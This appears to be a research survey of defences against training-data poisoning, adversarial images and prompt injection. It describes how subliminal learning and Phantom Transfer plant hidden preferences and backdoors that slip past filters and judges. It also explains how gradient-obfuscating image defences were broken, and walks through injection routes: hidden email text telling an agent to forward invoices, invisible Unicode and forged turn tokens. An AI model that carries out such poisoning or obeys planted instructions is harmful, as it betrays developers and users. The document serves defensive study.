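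The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no stated preference. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only two or three points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant.

In a further test, the teachers paraphrased insults about their own favourite animals, for example that dolphins are vicious bullies. Preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points and preference for eagles by 12.8. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so mentioning the animals did not explain the increases.

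A filter that reads one example at a time can find little evidence of the preference, because a neutral model could have written any of these sentences. The preference must come from small differences in wording across thousands of examples. The researchers read the paraphrases that another LLM judge had flagged and found nine softened or reversed insults, but they did not have people check the paraphrases more broadly, so some shifts in meaning may remain. The teacher and student were also copies of the same model. If subliminal learning requires shared weights, a developer who trains on text from an unrelated model would be protected.

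### Phantom Transfer and the judge that knew the attack

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a related attack that works between different models. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to the 52,000 requests in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, such as "Parliament". An LLM judge then rated the remaining answers three times, and they discarded every answer in which it found any favour towards the target. The surviving answers look like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

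They fine-tuned four student models on this data and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, religion or leader. Students trained on similar data from a neutral teacher almost never named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after the researchers applied various defences to its training data, which came from a different model, Gemma-3.

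| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove 10% at random, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Remove unusual words, using a clean copy of the dataset as a guide | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| LLM judge told the target and how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer with another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
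| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences, including the random removal. None of them reliably stopped the attack. Only the trained classifier succeeded completely, and only on Stalin, but it had the unrealistic advantage of having learned from examples of the same poison.

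The judge that was told the target and the method flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The same judge, which used GPT-5.1-mini, caught every poisoned example in two datasets designed to change a model's character through seemingly narrow facts, and a similar judge using GPT-5 caught every one in reconstructions of two other covert attacks. But Draganov and colleagues had already screened the poison using GPT-5.1-mini with a similar description before they tested the defence, so the judge was given examples that it had already missed three times. The test is fair because an adaptive attacker could screen poison the same way, but it doesn't show how much of the original, unscreened poison the judge would catch.

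Paraphrasing reduced the effect by more than the marginal amount they describe. With GPT-4.1 mini as the student, it more than halved the effect for three of the four targets, although the figure for the United Kingdom rose. With the larger GPT-4.1 as the student, the rate at which the model named Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%. Paraphrasing may fail because some of the signal lies in what an answer mentions. One answer listed "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." as things people forget for a party. The paraphrase changed the British "bin liners" to "trash bags", but a preference for certain examples or topics would survive a change of words.

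Such hints could also explain why the attack transfers between models that do not share weights. If most models have learned to associate the same phrases with Britain, a student could pick up the association from any teacher. Draganov and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not identified the features responsible.

### How much of the data has to be poisoned

In the main Phantom Transfer experiments, every training example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share that was poisoned. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. In the gibberish experiments, success depended instead on the number of poisoned documents.

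This difference affects who could carry out each attack. Someone who plants a few hundred web comments could not supply 40% of a training set. A company that publishes a ready-made fine-tuning dataset could supply all of it, and so could whoever controls the model that generates a developer's synthetic data.

The type of request also mattered. When the target was Catholicism, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as for a story, made the student name it more than half the time. The same number of poisoned answers to more constrained requests made it do so less than 20% of the time. A developer who uses outside data only for questions with one short correct answer would probably face less risk, but couldn't use that data to teach a model to write.

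All the students learned preferences together with brevity. The researchers did not test other aims, such as making a model write worse code. They also did not test whether people reading the data would notice patterns that the automated defences missed.

### Checking the finished model

When filtering fails, a developer can still test the trained model. Draganov and colleagues used an LLM to judge models' answers to direct questions, such as what their favourite thing is. It flagged every evaluation of models with a planted preference for Reagan, but also 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over several turns, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one.

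They then planted a backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism when a request mentioned Reagan. Half of the 50,000 training examples were poisoned, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor. Direct questioning also became much less effective, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it.

### Can a developer trace a trait to the examples that caused it?

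Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. It does not depend on what the example appears to be about, which should make it better suited to subliminal learning than a filter that reads the text. One standard measure, the influence function, is

influence of z on q = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

where z is a training example and q is a question with the suspect answer, such as a favourite animal. ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the model's loss on each. If the gradients point in similar directions, a training step on z also makes the model more likely to give the suspect answer. The matrix H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights, and H⁻¹ adjusts for directions in which the loss is unusually steep or flat. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so attribution methods approximate it or leave it out.

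Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on number sequences that transmitted a preference for an animal, using three open models with three animals each. They ranked the data by estimated influence, trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, and compared how often each named the animal. They then divided the difference by the effect of fine-tuning on the unfiltered data. A score of 1 means the difference was as large as that full effect, and 0 means the ranking did not separate the data.

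The most reliable method, EK-FAC, scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked individual tokens. When it ranked whole examples, its score was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The signal seems to be in a small share of the tokens, scattered over many examples, so averaging over an example dilutes it. Rathi and Radford's token filter could remove medical knowledge more selectively than a document filter for the same reason.

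The results also varied by animal, and Weckbecker and colleagues could not find out why. With one model, the top 30% of examples were enough to reproduce the full preference for dogs, and discarding the highest-ranked examples could push it below its original level. The same method ranked the elephant data much less cleanly. A developer would not know in advance which result to expect.

Attribution has a more basic limitation as a filter, because the developer has to train the biased model and suspect a specific bias, such as a preference for dogs, before asking which examples caused it.

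### Removing the trait from the weights

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a way around that limitation in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. Their method, STIFLE, searches for a trait in the weight changes that the data causes instead of filtering the data, and users don't need to know what the trait is.

The developer collects several datasets that one teacher generated for different tasks, such as code and summaries of news stories, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. Egan and colleagues assume that a subliminal trait changes the weights by nearly the same amount every time, because the teacher imposes it on everything. Useful skills should vary more, since writing code and summarising news require different ones. STIFLE therefore looks for a direction of change that is consistent across tasks:

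û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average weight change, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the changes vary between tasks. Suppose there are four tasks and only two directions. The changes along the trait direction are 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and those along a skill direction are 2, 2, 8 and 8. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. But the variances are 0.01 and 9. Because the two sets of changes are uncorrelated, applying S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. This gives 100 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate û points almost entirely along the trait.

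The developer can then subtract some or all of that direction from a new weight change. Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks. For each task they measured, they calculated the direction from the other nine. They report that for every task, some amount of subtraction removed the animal preference without harming performance on the task.

To find out what the trait is, the developer can multiply the subtraction by about five to eight, which overshoots and brings the trait back in an exaggerated form. The model then mentions the animal when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. The developer needs to know the trait to test for it, and needs that test to choose how much to subtract.

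STIFLE seems more useful than attribution against an unknown trait, but the evidence so far comes from one model and only from animal preferences. The method needs several datasets from the same teacher, so a developer who has only one can't use it. Egan and colleagues did not test backdoors, which might not affect every task equally. Because STIFLE relies on the trait being consistent across datasets, an adaptive attacker who controls the teacher could also try to vary the trait's strength between them. Egan and colleagues argue that a student would inherit an inconsistent trait less reliably, but they did not test such an attacker. STIFLE also always returns some direction, so a developer has to check that it represents a trait and not a skill common to all the tasks.

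### A small share of crowdsourced examples

An attacker can do harm with ordinary-looking examples without controlling most of a fine-tuning dataset. Many companies collect this data from users, who submit questions and answers or let the company keep their chatbot conversations. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a contributor who wants to steal questions that other people submitted.

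The contributor's poisoned examples make the model more likely to reproduce training questions when somebody asks for a question on a given topic. After the company releases the model, the contributor requests questions on many topics and collects the outputs. The contributor does not need to know which model the company started from, and needs access only to the text the finished model produces.

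With only 50 poisoned examples, the attacker could recover more of other people's questions almost word for word. The share recovered rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in a test with Qwen2.5-14B and a set of maths problems, and from 1.90% to 5.85% in a test with Llama-3.1-8B and a mixture of maths and coding. The company might not notice anything wrong, because the model can still answer maths questions normally.

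Furukawa and Oprea also tried several existing methods for detecting unusual or poisoned data. The best of them, an anomaly detector called CVDD, had an F1 score of 0.378. If precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, the formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They report that even this detector missed most of the poison. In their standard set-up, 100 of the 5,140 training examples were poisoned. If the detector flagged exactly 100 examples, an F1 score of 0.378 would mean that about 38 of them were poisoned and 62 were clean. The other 62 poisoned examples would stay in the training set, more than the 50 that had tripled the rate of theft.

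## Can adversarial noise be cleaned from an input before prediction?

An attacker creates adversarial examples at prediction time, so cleaning the training data does not stop them. Most research on cleaning adversarial examples uses photographs, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly without a person noticing.

A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small images in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Many tests let the attacker change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Suppose changing one number by that much lowers the network's score for the right class by 0.001. If the attacker changes all 3,072 numbers, each in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by about 3, which may be enough to make the network choose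 another class.

The attacker computes the gradient, which describes how the network's loss would change with each number in the image, and then moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker repeats both steps while staying within the limit.

People can still recognise a dog in a picture with much less detail, so a sanitiser that discards fine detail might remove the adversarial noise while keeping the dog recognisable.

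### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tests two simple ways to discard detail from an image. The first is to use fewer colour levels. A standard image has 256 levels per colour (8 bits), and cutting to 4 bits leaves 16. For handwritten digits, the paper uses a single bit, which turns every pixel either black or white. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with the cutoff at 0.5, an attacker who can add at most 0.3 can't turn a pixel white if it starts below 0.2. Accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.4% to 99.3%.

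The other way is smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it, which removes isolated specks. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from a wider area.

The table shows the accuracy lost on clean images and the average accuracy against a range of attacks. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Cleaning step | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
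| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.8% | 2.3% | 69.7% | 2.8% |
| 5-bit colour | 94.6% | 20.6% | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| 4-bit colour | 93.1% | 44.8% | 68.0% | 52.1% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 89.3% | 77.3% | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| Non-local smoothing | 91.2% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 57.1% |

With the median filter, accuracy can be higher on attacked ImageNet photographs than on clean ones because the attacks started from images that the network had classified correctly. More importantly, the attacker in these tests did not know about the cleaning step.

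Xu and colleagues used these steps to build a detector, and did not recommend any of them as a defence on its own. The detector compares the network's predictions before and after squeezing. If the network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 for the original image, but 0.2 and 0.8 for the squeezed one, the score is |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4. The detector computes this score for two or three squeezers and rejects the image if the highest score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean images in a training sample would exceed it.

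On new images, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks on the digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It also rejected 4%, 5% and 8% of the clean images, respectively. Its recall varied a lot between attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of successful examples from one of the oldest and simplest attacks.

Xu and colleagues then tested an adaptive attack on the digits, which searched for images that fooled the network while keeping the detector's score low. It succeeded 68% of the time with no limit on the changes, though many of the images looked obviously wrong. When they cut every change down to at most 0.3 after the search, it succeeded 1% of the time. This is a weaker test than searching for the best attack within the limit. The search also had no gradient through the step that reduced the colour levels, so it relied on restarting from random points.

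### JPEG, cropping and quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five cleaning steps on ImageNet. One was a reduction to 3-bit colour. Another was JPEG, the common compression format, which saves space by storing fine detail less precisely. The other three worked as follows:

- Cropping takes 30 random pieces of the image, enlarges each and averages the network's predictions.
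- Total variance minimisation drops a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest.
- Quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches.

Guo and colleagues retrained the network on images cleaned the same way, because quilting in particular severely reduced the accuracy of a network not trained on quilted images. The attacker knew the retrained network but not the cleaning step.

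| Cleaning step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under four attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cropping | 65.4% | 41–50% |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.3% | 31–48% |
| Quilting | 69.7% | 31–40% |

Without cleaning, the same kind of network scores about 76% on unattacked images, so these steps lower accuracy by 6 to 11 points. JPEG compression and coarser colour were weak defences in this test. Guo and colleagues thought the best cleaning steps would be random and hard to differentiate, because an attacker could not then compute a gradient through them.

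### How the cleaning step hid the gradient

That property turned out to help the defences pass tests more than it helped them stop attackers. With 4-bit colour, the allowed levels are 0, 1/15, 2/15 and so on. Moving a pixel from 0.400 to 0.401 changes nothing after rounding, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it makes no progress. But the network is still vulnerable. Moving a pixel from 0.43 to 0.44 crosses a rounding threshold, so the rounded value jumps from 0.40 to 0.47 and the cleaning step makes the attacker's change almost seven times larger.

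Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a simple way to recover a useful direction. Let g be the cleaning step and f the network's loss as a function of the image it receives. A good cleaning step changes a clean image very little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

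In the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker cleans the image, computes the network's gradient on the cleaned version, uses that gradient to change the original, and repeats. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. If the cleaning is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws to find a change that works against most of them.

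With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy under the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences to 0%, using the smallest change from the original tests. They also examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference that were said, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partially. The remaining two used adversarial training, which trains the network itself on adversarial examples.

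That count is now out of date, but researchers still use the paper's list of five warning signs. For example, an attacker who can see the gradient should do at least as well as one who can't, and an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. If a test shows otherwise, the attack it used is probably broken. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five signs and still depend on a hidden gradient.

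### Diffusion purification

One of the broken defences, PixelDefend, used a generative model (a model that produces new images) to make each input look more natural. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9%. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, revived the idea with a much better generative model.

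A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Their method, DiffPure, starts this process partway through:

1. It shrinks the input slightly and adds random noise: noisy image = √α × input + √(1 − α) × noise. A smaller α means more noise.
2. It runs the diffusion model from that noise level back to zero, which produces a clean-looking picture.
3. It passes this picture to an ordinary classifier.

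The method doesn't require retraining the classifier or any examples of attacks. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked images less alike. They also derived a limit on how far the purified image can be from the clean one, which grows as more noise is added. The method therefore has to add enough noise to remove the attack without changing the image too much.

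The following values come from a common noise schedule of 1,000 steps, with pixel values from −1 to 1.

| Noise steps | Input multiplied by | Standard deviation of noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

On this scale, an attacker limited to 8/255 can change each number by up to about 0.06. At 100 steps the noise on each number is five times larger, but the attack can still affect the result because it forms one pattern across all 3,072 numbers. The pattern's total length is about 0.06 × √3,072 = 3.3, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. At 300 steps, the noise is stronger than what remains of the picture.

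Nie and colleagues reported that their method achieved 89.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.6% under attack. They reported 65.2% under attack for the best network of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data. They admit that their method is too slow for real-time use.

### What better gradients did to the results

An attacker can in principle compute a gradient through the whole denoising process, but storing every step takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation. Numerical errors in this method can make the gradient inaccurate, which weakens the attack and makes the defence look stronger.

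In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) approximated the denoising with fewer steps, so that the whole calculation fitted in memory and could be differentiated directly. They ran 200 rounds of attack on each image, averaging over 20 random draws. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the same attack used the adjoint method.

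They also tested GDMP, a related defence that can steer the denoising so that the result stays close to the input.

| How GDMP measures closeness | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under Lee and Kim's attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Steering improves accuracy on clean images because it preserves more of the input, but it also preserves more of the attack. Tests with the older BPDA attack barely show the difference. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA works badly here because it treats the purifier's slope as 1. That is a fair approximation for JPEG and simple smoothing, which leave a clean image nearly unchanged, but not for a diffusion model, which changes even clean images a lot. The same paper finds that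 purifiers more often smooth over an attack than restore the original image.

Lee and Kim then built a stronger defence, with eight rounds of purification that use little noise at first and more towards the end. On CIFAR-10 it scored 88.4% under BPDA but 55.8% under their own attack, while an adversarially trained network of the same design scored 66.0%. On ImageNet, purification did better than the best adversarially trained network they tested, scoring 42.2% compared with 39.1% under attack and 70.7% compared with 63.9% on clean images. Combining the two methods did not help on CIFAR-10. Adding purification with 100 noise steps lowered an adversarially trained network's score under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%, perhaps because the network had never trained on purified images.

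All these figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. They are also imprecise, because attacking a diffusion model takes so much computation that researchers often test only 512 images, as *NADD* (2026) still did. A sample that small leaves a margin of error of about four points either way.

Recent work has not reversed the pattern. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients for these defences and describes random purification methods as particularly susceptible once the attacker's gradients are accurate. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested cleaning steps that take little computation on images of the kind of web-shop pages an AI agent reads, with changes large enough for a person to see.

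| Cleaning step | Cost on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the step | Accuracy, attacker aware of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

With only 60 pages, each accuracy under attack could be off by about ten points, but the drops are about three times that size. Eight years after Athalye and colleagues' paper, JPEG compression still loses most of its protection once the attacker knows about it.

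### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing gives up on removing the attack and instead limits what any attack of a given size can do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in 2019. The system makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, and p is more than half, then no attacker can change the answer by moving the image less than

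R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

Moving the image moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's path, with a share p of the cloud on the correct side. The centre of the cloud is then Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary, and the attacker has to move it that distance, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), to reduce the share to half. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.32 when p = 0.9 and 0.58 when p = 0.99. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, because the proof covers every change smaller than R.

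R is a small distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the attacker spreads a distance of 0.5 evenly over them, each changes by 0.0013, or a third of one of the 256 colour levels. Lee and Kim's ImageNet attacks could change every number by 4/255, which gives a distance of about 6.

The noise also lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier correctly labelled 67% of clean images, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of that design. It labelled 49% correctly with a guarantee of at least 0.5. Doubling σ allowed a guarantee of 1.0, but only on 37% of images, and reduced clean accuracy to 57%.

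The system has to estimate p from a sample. With σ = 0.25, a guarantee of 0.5 requires p to be at least 97.7%. Establishing that with 99.9% confidence takes about 300 noisy copies of one photograph, even if the network gives the same answer for all of them.

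## How is text cleaned before a language model reads it?

Small changes damage text more easily than images. A slightly blurred photograph is still recognisable, but a price with one changed digit is wrong. An attacker can also write an instruction in ordinary words that look like the rest of the text.

Suppose Maria, an office manager, asks her email agent to summarise a message from a furniture supplier. An attacker has broken into the supplier's account and added a sentence that Maria can't see. The message now has five sentences:

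1. The chairs will arrive on Thursday at 10.
2. Please sign the attached form and return it by Wednesday.
3. The total is £480.
4. (Hidden) An instruction telling Maria's assistant to forward her recent invoices to an outside address.
5. The van will need a parking space.

A good sanitiser would remove sentence 4 before the agent's language model reads the message, and keep the other four.

### Cleaning the characters

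Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several ways to write the same thing. The letter "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and the Latin alphabet has extra-wide copies for use in East Asian text. Unicode normalisation converts such variants to one form. Without it, a filter that looks for "invoices" would miss the same word in wide letters.

Mild normalisation merges only exact equivalents, such as the two ways of encoding "é". The stronger version that replaces wide letters also turns 10² into 102. Neither version replaces Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so replacing those requires a separate table.

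The attacker may have written sentence 4 in characters that don't appear on the screen. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes a block of Unicode that duplicates the ordinary keyboard characters but almost no font displays. Security researchers have reported since 2024 that several leading models can read and follow instructions written in these characters.

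Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested how often models obey invisible text by adding hidden instructions to 30 trivia questions, each telling the model to give a different answer. Some instructions used the invisible keyboard characters, and others used a binary encoding made of two zero-width characters. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed at most 1.1% of the time when they had no tools and no hint about the hidden text. With a tool for running Python code, which can decode the characters, the rate was 0–11%. When the prompt also told the model about the hidden text, the rate reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. An attacker who controls only an email can't add that hint to the agent's instructions, but one who controls a tool's description might be able to. The hidden instructions were harmless, so the results don't show how often a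 model would agree to forward Maria's invoices.

Deleting every invisible character would stop this attack, but it would also damage legitimate text. Persian uses a zero-width non-joiner inside many words, for example after a verb prefix, and without it the letters on either side would join. Zero-width joiners affect the shapes of combined consonants in several Indic scripts. They also combine several emoji into one, such as a family, which would otherwise appear as separate people.

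The Persian non-joiner is one of the two characters in the binary code that Graves tested, so its presence alone isn't enough reason for a filter to remove it. He recommends removing the patterns that such codes produce. A run of a hundred zero-width characters between two English words is suspicious, but a single one in the middle of a Persian verb is normal.

Even the invisible keyboard characters have legitimate uses. The Scottish flag emoji contains several, and *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* proposes that teachers hide them in assignments to detect students who paste the whole text into a chatbot. A sanitiser that removed these characters would also remove the teacher's watermark.

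### Markup and forged markers

Most emails contain HTML, the code that tells a program how to display text. The attacker could have used it to hide sentence 4 as white text on a white background, like the line in the job candidate's CV. Stripping out the HTML leaves the sentence in place as plain text, like the other four. A more thorough program first works out what Maria would see, then discards everything else. But honest senders also hide some text, such as descriptions of images for blind readers. Converting a table to plain text can also separate a price from its item.

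Chat models have their own markup, special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins. An attacker can type the name of one of these tokens into an email. If the agent's software converts that name into the real token, the model receives sentence 4 as though Maria had sent it. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested forged turns on 296 classification and question-answering items. With some models, adding a sentence that told the model to treat the text as data stopped a plain injection but not a forged turn. Preventing the text from producing the special token did stop the forged turn.

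*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) applies a similar encoding to everything an agent's tools return. The encoding changes only the tokens that represent the characters, so no text is lost. *SPILLWAY* (2026) instead replaces forged turns and the text inside them with a placeholder, as part of a system that also limits what the agent may do.

Forged markers are the part of prompt injection that most resembles SQL injection. They come from a fixed list, so a program can reliably neutralise them. But if the attacker writes sentence 4 in plain, visible English, with no markers or invisible characters, none of these rules will remove it, and a sanitiser has to filter it by meaning.

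### Blocking the whole email

A blocking classifier estimates how likely an email is to contain an attack, and the agent never receives an email that scores above a threshold. The classifier doesn't have to locate the attack, but blocking the email means Maria loses the delivery time and the price along with sentence 4. A small classifier that outputs only a score can't carry out an instruction, although unusual wording can fool it. If the classifier is a language model, the email can also include instructions to it.

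False alarms are a particular problem for an agent because it may read many items during one task. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of clean items, independently of each other, and a task requires ten clean items, the chance of finishing without a false alarm is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

*AutoDojo* (2026) reports how an agent built on GPT-4o-mini scored on three sets of tasks. Without attacks or a defence, it scored 65%, 35% and 40%. With ProtectAI, a widely used classifier, it scored 5%, 0% and 0%. With PromptGuard, a more lenient classifier, it scored 55%, 40% and 30%, but PromptGuard stopped few attacks from a fixed list. These attacks succeeded 44%, 20% and 71% of the time with PromptGuard, and 41%, 29% and 80% without it.

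The false positive rate can also depend on the field. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, tested the detector DataSentinel on tool results from eight fields. The detector wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless results in six of the fields, but 48% in entertainment and 46% in language tasks. They attribute false alarms like these to detectors that treat any instruction as an attack.

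### Deleting instructions addressed to an AI

A tagger labels each word or token "keep" or "delete", so it can remove sentence 4 and leave the rest. Tagging is harder than blocking because the tagger has to find where the attack begins and ends.

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) simplified the task by removing every instruction addressed to an AI and keeping instructions addressed to people. A tagger that looks for malice needs context, because a request to forward invoices could be an attack in one email and routine office work in another. In Maria's email, CommandSans should keep sentence 2, which asks her to sign a form, and delete sentence 4, which addresses her assistant. In its abstract, *CommandSans* calls this approach an "over-approximation", since it also removes harmless instructions.

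To train the tagger, the team had GPT-4 mark the instructions directed at an AI in 4,000 samples from two public datasets that contained no attacks. They checked 100 samples from each run by hand, and on average fewer than 5% had wrong labels. They then trained a small model with 279 million parameters to predict the labels.

They chose a model that can only label text because GPT-4 would have been unsafe in this role. In one example, an email contained an instruction to skip certain passages when looking for instructions. GPT-4 followed it and returned the email with the attack unmarked. The small model can still mislabel a token, but it cannot follow instructions.

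A second version, CommandSans*, was also trained on about 5,000 artificial tool results that contained prompt injections. The team added random characters and HTML tags to the training text so the tagger would learn to handle them.

Das and colleagues tested both versions on AgentDojo, which has 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for agents and 629 combinations of task and attack. The table shows the results for an agent built on GPT-4o.

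| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.07% | 46.89% | 34.67% |
| Blocking detector | 7.22% | 7.80% | 0.00% |
| Tagger trained to find attacks | 79.38% | 53.95% | 21.92% |
| CommandSans | 74.23% | 63.01% | 5.80% |
| CommandSans* | 77.32% | 63.75% | 3.48% |

The blocking detector stopped every attack, but it also prevented the agent from doing almost any work. Attacks succeeded much more often against the tagger trained to find attacks than against CommandSans. The two have similar designs, which suggests that AI-directed instructions are easier to recognise than malicious ones, although differences in training data could explain part of the gap.

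Cleaning probably doesn't make an agent better at tasks without attacks. The rise from 69% to 77% is only eight tasks out of 97 and could be chance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility without attacks fell from 79% to 74% with CommandSans* and to 68% with CommandSans. The test is too small to rule out a loss of several points, though Das and colleagues describe the loss as insignificant. Successful attacks on Gemini fell much more clearly, from 16% to under 1% with CommandSans*.

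The average for GPT-4o also combines very different results from different kinds of task. In the messaging tasks, CommandSans* cut the attack success rate from 92% to 8%. In the travel tasks, the rate stayed at 11% with CommandSans* and rose to 22% with CommandSans.

The two versions also differed on BIPIA, a test that places malicious instructions in several kinds of document. These are the attack success rates with GPT-4o:

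| Defence | Emails | Tables | Summaries | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.5% | 63.0% | 61.5% | 35.5% |
| Blocking detector | 6.5% | 56.0% | 63.0% | 37.5% |
| CommandSans | 5.5% | 11.0% | 3.5% | 35.0% |
| CommandSans* | 18.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% | 33.0% |

CommandSans* did much worse than CommandSans on tables, despite being trained on more data, and both versions barely helped on code. Das and colleagues say that neither version's training data closely matched tables or code. When they examined individual cases, they found that the taggers had removed the malicious instructions but left the accompanying malicious code. The taggers had been trained to find instructions to an AI rather than instructions to a computer, such as code.

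In another test, the team cleaned texts that contained an added instruction and compared the results with the originals. About 82% matched exactly. The rest still contained part of the instruction or had lost harmless words.

### What human attackers found

Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack CommandSans. The target was an email agent that could read, search and send messages. Each attacker could place one email in its inbox, and a user then asked for a summary of emails about a bank. The attacker won if the agent sent the summary to an outside address or sent someone else a message the organisers had specified.

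The attackers knew the agent's design and had its source code, but not the tagger's trained weights. They could turn off the defence to check that an attack worked without it. After each attempt, they saw what CommandSans had removed from the email and could revise it.

They made 360 submissions, and the attack success rate was 2.82%, or about ten emails, compared with 34.37% without the defence. All but one of the successful emails seem to have disguised the spelling of key words so that the tagger missed them. The exception presented the attacker's request as a third party's compliance rules.

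The low rate is encouraging because the attackers had feedback and time to adapt. But it is a share of submissions, and a real attacker could reuse any email that works. The task was also simple, which may explain why the agent kept nearly 100% of its utility.

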